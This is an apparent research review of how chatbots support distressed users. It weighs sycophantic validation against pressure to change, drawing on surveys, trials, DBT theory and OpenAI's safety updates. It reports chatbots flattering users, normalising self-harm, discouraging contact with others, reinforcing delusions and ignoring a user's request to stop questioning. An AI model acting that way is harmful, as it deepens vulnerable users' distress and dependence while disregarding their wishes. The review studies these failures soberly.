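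Loneliness fell a little across the whole trial, and so did time spent with other people. But every participant used ChatGPT, so Fang and colleagues can't say whether it caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

### What distressed users say about it

People with serious problems mostly say that chatbots help them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of Reddit posts about using AI while in distress and a survey of 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half of those surveyed had thought about suicide in the past year, and a fifth had injured themselves without meaning to die.

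| What they reported | Share of the 202 |
|---|---|
| Conversations were often or very often helpful or relieving | 74.8% |
| Conversations were often or very often harmful or destabilising | 3.0% |
| A chatbot had been sycophantic | 73.8% |
| A chatbot had normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief | 54.0% |

Many people therefore found chatbots helpful and had also seen them behave badly. People who had thought about suicide reported similar benefits to those who had not, but they reported more of the harmful replies in the last row of the table, more reliance on the chatbot and more destabilising conversations. Of the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital that year, 19 had received at least one of these harmful replies. An average satisfaction score would show neither the mix of good and bad experiences nor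 the differences between groups.

Sycophancy had the strongest correlation with bad outcomes of any chatbot behaviour the researchers measured (0.39 after they adjusted for distress and amount of use). Warmth correlated with good outcomes (0.36). Linehan's distinction predicts this pattern. But generic, repetitive replies correlated with bad outcomes almost as strongly as sycophancy did (0.37), and dull replies would not be expected to reinforce self-harm. People who came away feeling worse may remember the chatbot as both fawning and useless. Or dull replies may themselves do harm, as the frustration argument suggests, by making a desperate person feel that nobody has listened.

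In the survey, 107 people said it was very important to them to stay safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, and 61% of them said AI helped them do so often or almost every time. Among the 98 who answered a question about holding off from acting on such urges, those whose chatbots helped them organise their thoughts were most likely to say they had held off. Respondents were recalling the past year, and the survey can't show what they would have done otherwise. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that chatbots mainly keep such people stuck.

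Harmful replies were no more common among frequent users than among occasional ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea, which many readers have taken from the MIT and OpenAI trial, that time spent with a chatbot is the main danger. What the chatbot says, and to whom, may matter more.

The most common reason survey respondents gave for choosing a chatbot over a friend was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62%). Far fewer mentioned the cost of professional help, and most respondents were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. If Varadarajan and colleagues are right, a chatbot that only says "please talk to someone" may not address the user's reason for turning to it.

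### Coming back for more reassurance

Vecchione and colleagues interviewed people who used chatbots for emotional support. Some described a habit close to the one that worries clinicians, returning to the chatbot repeatedly about the same relationship conflict or seeking reassurance that they knew was sycophantic. One woman said the chatbot had encouraged her to overthink and dissect every conversation, when she could probably "have just moved on a lot faster".

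Another participant said that the chatbot's constant questions made her spiral, and that talking to her therapist afterwards settled the matter. Her experience complicates the complaint that chatbots ask too few questions. A therapist asks what happened before the injury because the answer affects what the therapist does next, but a chatbot that ends every reply with a question may only be keeping the conversation going. Some participants found it hard to make the chatbot stop. One told it to ask nothing more, and it still sent the last message.

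*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) paraphrases a similar account from a Reddit user with health anxiety. The user knew that asking for statistics about illness led to spiralling. ChatGPT supplied the figures without question and offered to find more, which left the user "stuck in the cycle". The chatbot could have this effect without being soothing, just by helping with a request that a therapist for health anxiety might have wanted to discuss first.

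In the same Reddit discussions, Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, isolation or mental illness often deliberately sought affirmation from chatbots. They conclude that removing sycophancy altogether might be a mistake. Some of these users may want what Linehan would call validation, which a chatbot could give without endorsing everything they do.

Knowing about the problem only partly protected people. Several of the people Vecchione's team interviewed had told their chatbots not to flatter them, but they had to keep correcting the chatbots, which is hardest when someone is upset. The interviews make it plausible that chatbots reinforce reassurance-seeking in some people, but they can't show how many, or whether those people would otherwise have sought reassurance from web searches or friends.

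### Cases from clinics and courts

Psychologists report both benefits and harms among patients who talk to chatbots. *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* (Dolan, 2026) describes an American Psychological Association survey from April 2026. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed patients feeling supported or validated, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping. However, 36% had seen a patient become dependent, and 15% had seen distorted thinking or delusions related to the conversations.

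These are percentages of psychologists, not patients, so a psychologist with forty patients counts towards the 36% if one of them has become dependent. Only about 6% of the psychologists the association could reach completed the survey, and those with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Of those who responded, 97% agreed that chatbots might inadvertently reinforce negative behaviours or delusional beliefs, but that doesn't mean they had seen it happen.

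Medical records give some support to the more serious worries. PsyPost describes a study in which Danish researchers read clinicians' notes that mentioned chatbots and identified 38 patients who may have been harmed by using them. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in eleven cases. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* adds that the notes also suggested worse mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders in some patients. However, clinicians wrote these notes for other purposes, and worsening delusions may lead a patient to talk to a chatbot more.

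Lawsuits contain more detail than most clinical anecdotes, because families can quote from the conversations. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide, and the company denied responsibility. A complaint gives one side's account, and even a complete record of the conversations couldn't show what Adam would have done without them. Such a case may still show that a company's safeguards failed.

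Allegations can also come to look like findings when researchers cite them. Ibrahim and colleagues write in their introduction that a single conversation with sycophantic AI has been shown, in severe cases, to make self-harm more likely. They cite a newspaper article about Raine. It describes a terrible case, but it isn't an experiment, and Raine had talked to ChatGPT over a much longer period than one conversation.

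### The case that this support helps

The psychiatrist Allen Frances thinks that a bot's validation can help people with milder problems. This is plausible, since depressed clients generally improve with supportive therapy. But he and Luciana Ramos also compiled a catalogue of harms from academic databases and news articles, which implicated more than two dozen chatbots, according to Al-Sibai's *Harm Induction*. The two positions are compatible if people with mild problems are a minority of those harmed.

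Chatbots have also relieved symptoms in trials. The strongest example is Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth built for therapy and tested on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), users' depression symptoms fell by about 51% over four weeks, and their anxiety symptoms by about 31%. The other participants were on a waiting list, and people on waiting lists often improve somewhat too, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to Therabot.

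A review of 39 randomised trials found smaller average benefits, of 0.31 standard deviations for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. It rated 35 of the trials as having a high risk of bias, largely because participants always know whether they are talking to a chatbot.

These trials are weak evidence that comfort alone helps, because therapeutic chatbots usually also teach something. Woebot takes users through lessons from cognitive behavioural therapy, and Wysa offers structured exercises. If such products work, that may be because they encourage change, which would fit Finkelstein and Rizvi's argument. Clinicians also monitored the people using Therabot and could step in, whereas nobody monitors ChatGPT users in this way.

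The argument that some people can't get other care doesn't depend on these trials. One person Vecchione and colleagues interviewed couldn't afford therapy even at a reduced rate. For someone in that position, a chatbot that only comforts may still be better than having nobody, which is often the realistic alternative.

That reasoning is least comfortable when applied to the people it matters most for, those whose only support is AI. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16% said they were in this position, and 70% of that group had thought about suicide in the past year. They have the most to gain from a chatbot that is always available, but they have nobody else to notice if it begins to agree with something dangerous.

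### What the studies didn't measure

None of these studies varied a chatbot's stance and then measured self-harm, avoidance or reassurance-seeking. Cheng's participants reported how willing they were to apologise, Ibrahim's whether they meant to follow advice, and Kirk's how sad they were when a conversation ended. Varadarajan's survey covered both self-harm and sycophancy, but relied on people's recollections of the same year. The claim that comfort without pressure strengthens harmful coping in chatbot users therefore still rests on theory, the therapy trials and individual cases.

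SmarterArticles reports that Alexander Diel, John Torous, Pim Cuijpers and others reached a similar view in a large review of chatbot harms, published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 20 August 2026. They narrowed 3,137 papers down to 119 and listed 22 kinds of harm to mental health, but described the conceptual work on these harms as speculative. They concluded that it remains unclear how often sycophancy occurs and how it affects users. Researchers have counted sycophantic replies in many tests, but the tests' definitions and conversations differ too much to give a rate for ordinary use.

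Self-harm is hard to study in a general sample because it is uncommon. Each group in Ibrahim's three-week experiment had about 340 people. Suppose, using invented rates, that 2% of adults like them would injure themselves in that time, and that a sycophantic chatbot raised this to 3%. The researchers would expect about seven cases in one group and ten in the other, a difference that often arises by chance. Across millions of users, the same increase would be a disaster. Finding no effect in a general sample would therefore be very weak evidence that sycophantic chatbots don't increase self-harm.

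To find an effect, researchers would have to recruit people who already self-harm or avoid what distresses them, and follow them closely. It would be unethical to assign these people to a chatbot that approves of self-harm, but researchers could compare a chatbot that only validates feelings with one that also asks about coping. They could then count how often people in each group injured themselves, kept appointments or returned to the chatbot with the same worry.

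### Why a month may be too short

In the 2002 trial with heroin users, the women who got validation without change strategies did well for eight months before their drug use began to rise. Linehan's team would have missed this if they had stopped after four weeks, as Kirk's and Fang's teams did. A user might likewise manage well with a chatbot's comfort until something happens that comfort can't help with, such as a bereavement, and only then discover that she never learned another way to cope.

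Short studies can also exaggerate harm. The suicidal adolescents in supportive therapy did worse than those in DBT at first but later caught up on most measures. Social satisfaction in Ibrahim's experiment might likewise recover once the chatbot's novelty wears off. Benefits can fade too. According to SmarterArticles, a 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues found no substantial effect of chatbots on depression or anxiety three months later.

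The studies differ in amount of use as well as length. Fang's participants averaged just over five minutes a day with ChatGPT. In Vecchione's study, the participants who kept diaries had sessions lasting from fifteen minutes to four hours, sometimes with the chatbot open in the background while they cooked or worked. One man who cut back after using it for hours at a time said he felt something like withdrawal. We can learn little about someone like him from an experiment in which people are asked to use a chatbot for five minutes a day.

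### Why people keep using it

The women in validation therapy stayed even as the group's heroin use rose, and Kirk's experiment suggests one reason why chatbot users might also stay if the harm is slow and they aren't getting better. Psychologists distinguish *liking* something, which means enjoying it, from *wanting* it, which means feeling drawn to have it again. The two usually go together, but someone can want to keep scrolling through a feed they stopped enjoying an hour ago.

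At first, people rated the friendlier versions an average of 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but this gap shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Meanwhile, people became sadder about conversations ending. About 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more would show this pattern.

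The researchers call this "dependency", which may be too strong a word. They measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People can be sad to lose something without depending on it. But the finding does show that a company can't assume a returning user enjoys the conversations more, let alone that they help her.

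People also return for other reasons. They may have no one else awake at three in the morning, or they may not want to worry their friends again. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night might be making no progress, or might be getting through a bad year the only way she can. We would learn more from what she does on a night when she can't use it than from how often she uses it.

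## Can a chatbot combine validation with pressure to change?

Women who binge when they are upset mostly say they want a coach that both validates them and encourages change. In *Application of three different coaching strategies through a virtual coach*, Dol, Bode and colleagues (2021) wrote short stories about two women with this habit and gave each story a reply from a virtual coach. The coach used one of three DBT strategies, which were validating the woman, focusing on change, or combining the two. In one story, Anita craves biscuits but leaves them in the jar, and in the other, Lisanne has just binged and feels bad about herself. Dieticians invited their clients to take part, and nearly nine in ten participants saw themselves in the character, at least more or less.

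Participants liked the validating reply to Anita, in which the coach told her she could be proud of resisting. A DBT therapist would also be warm at that point, because Anita had coped well. Participants were less satisfied with the validating reply to Lisanne. They found it kind, but one wrote that it "is not offering anything to prevent a binge next time". They all rejected the coach's remark that eating is soothing, which one said "justifies eating behaviour". Many wanted the coach to ask what had happened before the binge, which is how a chain analysis starts.

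The participants denied that food comforts anyone, perhaps because they felt too guilty about their own eating to admit it. Linehan would agree with them only in part. Dol and colleagues cite evidence that eating does comfort people like Lisanne while they eat, and that the shame comes afterwards. A DBT therapist could acknowledge the comfort as long as she also mentioned the shame.

The study measured which reply participants preferred but didn't count their binges. They were judging advice to a fictional woman and were probably calmer than she was. Dol and colleagues write that the majority preferred the combined reply but don't say how many. Their totals also differ between the abstract (71 women), the methods (76 who finished the study) and a table (144 story readings). Still, the study is a reason to doubt that people with a harmful habit only want to hear that it's fine.

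### Chatbots that teach skills

Several research teams have built chatbots that encourage change, and the trial of Therabot had the most impressive results. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports that the chatbot prompted users every day for four weeks, so contact didn't depend on a crisis. Users could also start a conversation whenever they wanted, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). They used Therabot for about six hours on average during those weeks. Four weeks after the prompts stopped, their symptoms were still better than those of people on the waiting list.

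Staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and correct 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. Because the comparison group had no chatbot, the trial can't show whether users got better because they learned something or because they had something kind to talk to. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active comparison. The ideal comparison for testing the argument about validation would be a version of Therabot that only sympathised.

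*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, found that users felt more resilient but no less depressed, anxious or stressed. They weren't a clinical group, so these symptoms had little room to improve.

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the chatbot closest to DBT. Sixty adults had thirteen sessions with it over four weeks. They told the chatbot about something stressful, and it then suggested one of 48 DBT skills. Half the participants also wore a ring that recorded their sleep, heart rate and activity, and their version of the chatbot used these data. On a 40-point scale, average stress fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the group with rings and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the group without them. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the researchers had not assigned people to them at random.

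Both groups were offered DBT skills, so the study tests the effect of the ring data and cannot show whether skills add anything to sympathy. It also excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis or substantial distress. Both versions of the chatbot suggested grounding (steadying oneself by attending to the present) in more than half of their sessions, and most participants in both groups complained of generic or repetitive suggestions. The version without ring data had a summary of earlier conversations, yet it referred back to a technique it had suggested before in only 2.1% of sessions.

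Therapists found a similar weakness in a chatbot for *behavioural activation*, a treatment for depression in which people plan enjoyable or meaningful activities instead of waiting until they feel like doing them. In *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025) had the chatbot run a first session with 48 simulated patients, and ten psychotherapists rated the results from 1 to 7.

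| What the chatbot did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Planned activities with the user | 5.98 |
| Validated feelings | 5.81 |
| Identified what might get in the way | 4.88 |
| Found ways around those obstacles | 4.56 |
| Told the user to keep track of activities and mood | 4.02 |

The chatbot could validate and plan, but it did less well at preparing for the plan to fail, which matters a great deal with depressed people. One therapist objected when it recommended an evening nap, since the patient would probably stay in bed. The simulated patients also made the chatbot's job easier. The therapists complained that these patients showed "very little resistance", whereas real patients often say that nothing sounds appealing.

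### How easily can one make a chatbot less agreeable?

Two short sentences of instruction measurably change a chatbot's replies. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instruction, once as the writer's close friend and once as their therapist. Two other models then scored how much each reply soothed the writer, offered another way of seeing things, and endorsed the writer's own view of what had happened and who was to blame. The table shows how much each role changed these scores, in standard deviations.

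| Change from the ordinary reply | As a friend | As a therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Offering another view | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsing the writer's view | +0.21 | −0.10 |

The therapist replies were the most soothing and the least likely to agree, which is roughly what Linehan would want. The friend replies tended towards sycophancy. Someone who asks ChatGPT to talk to her like a friend may therefore get more agreement along with the friendlier tone.

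These shifts are small, though, and an instruction may not change the model's tendencies very deeply. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) concludes that giving models a therapy protocol shifts their responses slightly without overcoming their underlying bias. Chi's team also scored only first replies, and "endorsing" meant agreeing with an interpretation or a moral judgement, not with a way of coping. So GPT-5.6 could have become less likely to blame Joan while remaining just as likely to let Ruth cancel her plans.

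Users may not notice the difference. When 94 ordinary adults read a sample of the replies, they rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. By majority vote, they spotted only 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had agreed on. Dol's participants did notice when the coach called eating soothing, but they were reading about a habit they already condemned in themselves. A person who is sure that her friend has abandoned her has no reason to be suspicious when a chatbot agrees.

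### Does more pressure work better?

The nearest thing to a direct test is a study of smokers, *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot*. He, Basar and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 229 smokers to one of two chatbots with human-written scripts. One used *motivational interviewing*, in which a counsellor draws out the person's own reasons to change and leaves the decision to them. The other was confrontational. It gave advice without being asked and, if a smoker said that smoking only at parties wasn't so bad, supplied facts to show otherwise.

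Smokers liked the gentler chatbot more. Their intention to quit and their confidence that they could both rose after talking to either chatbot, and the researchers found no additional evidence that the gentle style motivates people better. The trial had no group that got only sympathy, so it can't show that either kind of pressure helped. It also lasted only two short sessions and measured intentions, and many smokers who intend to quit don't.

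Both chatbots pressed the smoker to change, so the trial compared two ways of applying pressure. Ibrahim's three-week experiment included a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, but its main results concerned people's social lives. No trial seems to have varied how much a chatbot challenges people who harm themselves or avoid what they fear.

One small study instead kept the pressure constant and varied the warmth. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built three WhatsApp coaches for physical activity, and 13 people tried all of them over six weeks. Participants could hardly tell which coach was the empathetic one, and they often rated the unempathetic one as more useful. Yet their step counts rose more with the warmer versions, and they became willing to follow advice sooner. The sample is too small to settle the question, but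 if the result holds up, validation helps people act on advice even when they don't notice it, and a company that tried to reduce sycophancy by making its chatbot cold would lose that benefit.

### What OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do

OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT responds to distressed users several times since 2025. In August of that year, it made GPT-5 the default model. OpenAI reports in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 reduced poor responses to mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o, and also reduced sycophancy and unhealthy reliance. It also says that its safeguards needed strengthening in long conversations.

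OpenAI went further in an update that October, working with more than 170 mental health experts to teach the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). It estimates that responses below its standards fell by 65% to 80%. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* explains that the new model is also meant to discourage users from becoming exclusively attached to it.

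OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* scores the August and October versions on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score for replies about mental health rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976. The score for users who intended to harm themselves started higher and rose less, from 0.874 to 0.933. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic, so the 0.273 score doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed most distressed users in August.

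In a later announcement, OpenAI describes training ChatGPT to notice risk that emerges gradually, from subtle or changing cues, and to reply with that context in mind. This could help with cases like the eating disorder conversations that Mpathic's clinicians designed, in which no single message looks alarming.

Guiding someone towards a professional is a kind of pressure to change, so OpenAI isn't aiming for validation alone. Its rule to affirm feelings but not ungrounded beliefs also resembles Linehan's distinction. But most of these measures deal with emergencies, delusions and dependence, so they may do little for someone like the patient with panic disorder who wanted to skip an appointment.

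### The parts of a combined reply

Suppose the same patient asks again whether to go this afternoon. To respond as a DBT therapist would, a chatbot would need to do five things, though not all in one message.

| Part | What it might sound like | What the chatbot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the feeling | "You've been dreading this all day. That's exhausting." | The user's message |
| Decline to endorse the coping | "I wouldn't skip it just because you feel panicky." | Knowledge of what skipping would cost |
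| Ask what the person wants | "Would you like help getting there?" | Consent, which includes accepting a no |
| Offer one step | "Could you go as far as the waiting room, then decide?" | Knowledge of what the person has tried |
| Return to it later | "How did it go on Tuesday?" | Memory, and permission to ask |

At the lower of Linehan's six levels of validation, validating the feeling takes the least information. The chatbot can detect that the patient is frightened, but it can't yet determine whether the fear makes sense because of the patient's history or because the last appointment went badly.

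Declining to endorse the coping is hard because the chatbot may not know whether it is harmful. Skipping a haircut appointment hardly matters, and someone with flu should probably stay at home. When the chatbot can't tell, it can ask what the appointment is for before giving an opinion, which is still much better than giving permission.

Asking what the person wants partly serves the same purpose as the agreement that DBT clients make before treatment. It covers much less, since saying yes in one conversation does not commit someone to a year of therapy. If the person says they only want to complain, the chatbot can reasonably let them, because one evening of sympathy probably does no harm. If they say so every evening for a month, a chatbot with a memory could mention it. If someone has just hurt herself, as Ruth had, the chatbot should ask whether she is safe before it asks about her goals.

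Offering one step mostly takes restraint. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) includes an instruction to reflect or validate the feeling, then make one small supportive move, all within 25 words. The top model on *DistressBench* wrote about thirty times as much. A short reply leaves out things that might have helped, but a person in a panic is more likely to do one thing than to choose among nine. The step also has to suit the person. After reading the therapists' criticisms, Kuhlmeier and colleagues told their chatbot to help users make if-then plans, such as going for a fifteen-minute walk if it is ten o'clock. They haven't yet tested whether the new instructions work.

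Chatbots leave out returning to the step later more often than any other part, and lack of memory only partly explains this. The stress chatbot had its summaries but seldom used them to ask about an old suggestion. Li's coaches were more reliable because the researchers had them ask in every session whether participants had managed the activity they had discussed. Participants also got a text reminder every 48 hours to talk to the coach. Any company with a reminder system could copy this. One therapist in Kuhlmeier's study thought it would help, saying "a next appointment or a fixed time always helps" because patients otherwise often don't do their homework.

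Following up on self-harm is more delicate than following up on a walk. Ruth might not want a message about it to appear while she is showing a colleague a photograph on her phone. She might also feel ashamed if she hurt herself again and the chatbot asked. If it does ask, it needs to be able to respond usefully when she says she has.

A chatbot may not have to get everything right from the start. *Is AI making your crisis worse?* (Goichman-Magril, 2026), an article by a clinical psychologist, describes another result from the study by Weilnhammer's team. When the researchers replaced one of the chatbot's replies in a worsening simulated conversation with a more measured reply, the rest of the conversation improved, though a real user might have argued with the new reply.

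### When pressure goes wrong

A chatbot that challenges people will sometimes challenge the wrong thing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, built one on GPT-4 to help users question distorted thoughts. Nineteen young adults used it, and four mental health professionals who read the conversations thought it followed the method well and asked good questions. But it also treated healthy anger as a thought to correct, and it kept going when a user's answers had become short and bored. One reviewer said its cheerfulness could "feel almost invalidating" to someone who really was being mistreated by other people.

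Linehan's first clients had reacted to pressure in much the same way, and some had dropped out, though their therapist could at least see their faces. The chatbot in Wang's study took "maybe" as a yes, but a reviewer pointed out that it is often closer to a no. The same reviewer warned that anxious people tend to agree with any question that ends in "right?" because they want to please whoever is asking, which is a problem for a chatbot that relies on consent. The panic patient might agree to go to the waiting room, never go, and feel too embarrassed to open the app again.

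Users who dislike being challenged can also switch to a more agreeable product. The smokers preferred the gentler chatbot, and Cheng's participants preferred the sycophantic one. But Chi's raters found the therapist replies just as helpful as the friend replies, so users may not mind disagreement that comes with enough comfort.

A company could lose some users and still do more good. Suppose that 40% of anxious users keep their appointments with a chatbot that only comforts them, 60% with one that combines comfort and pressure, and 30% with a flattering rival. If a fraction *x* of users leave the combined chatbot for the rival, the share who keep their appointments is

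0.60 × (1 − *x*) + 0.30 × *x*

This stays above 40% unless more than two-thirds of them leave. The figures are invented, and they don't show who leaves. If the people in most danger leave soonest, the average could improve while those people get worse. The company would also lose the revenue from everyone who left, whether or not the rest were better off.

The most serious mistakes happen when the user's complaint is justified. Goichman-Magril suggests that someone who complains about a partner often needs to hear questions such as "What was your role in this?" That is a good question after an ordinary row, but asking it of a woman whose boyfriend hits her implies that she is partly to blame. One of Wang's reviewers had the same worry about practical advice, since a chatbot may unknowingly encourage a user to talk to someone violent.

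Avoidance can look the same whether or not the fear behind it is justified. Suppose a woman writes that she has stopped seeing her friends because her boyfriend gets angry when she goes out. If he sulks for an hour, staying in may be a habit worth breaking, and a little pressure might help. But if she is afraid of him, staying in may be keeping her safe, and a chatbot that urges her to go out could get her hurt. In that case, the chatbot should tell her that her fear is justified and help her think about safety. Before giving any advice about going out, it can ask what happens when he gets angry to find out which case it is dealing with.
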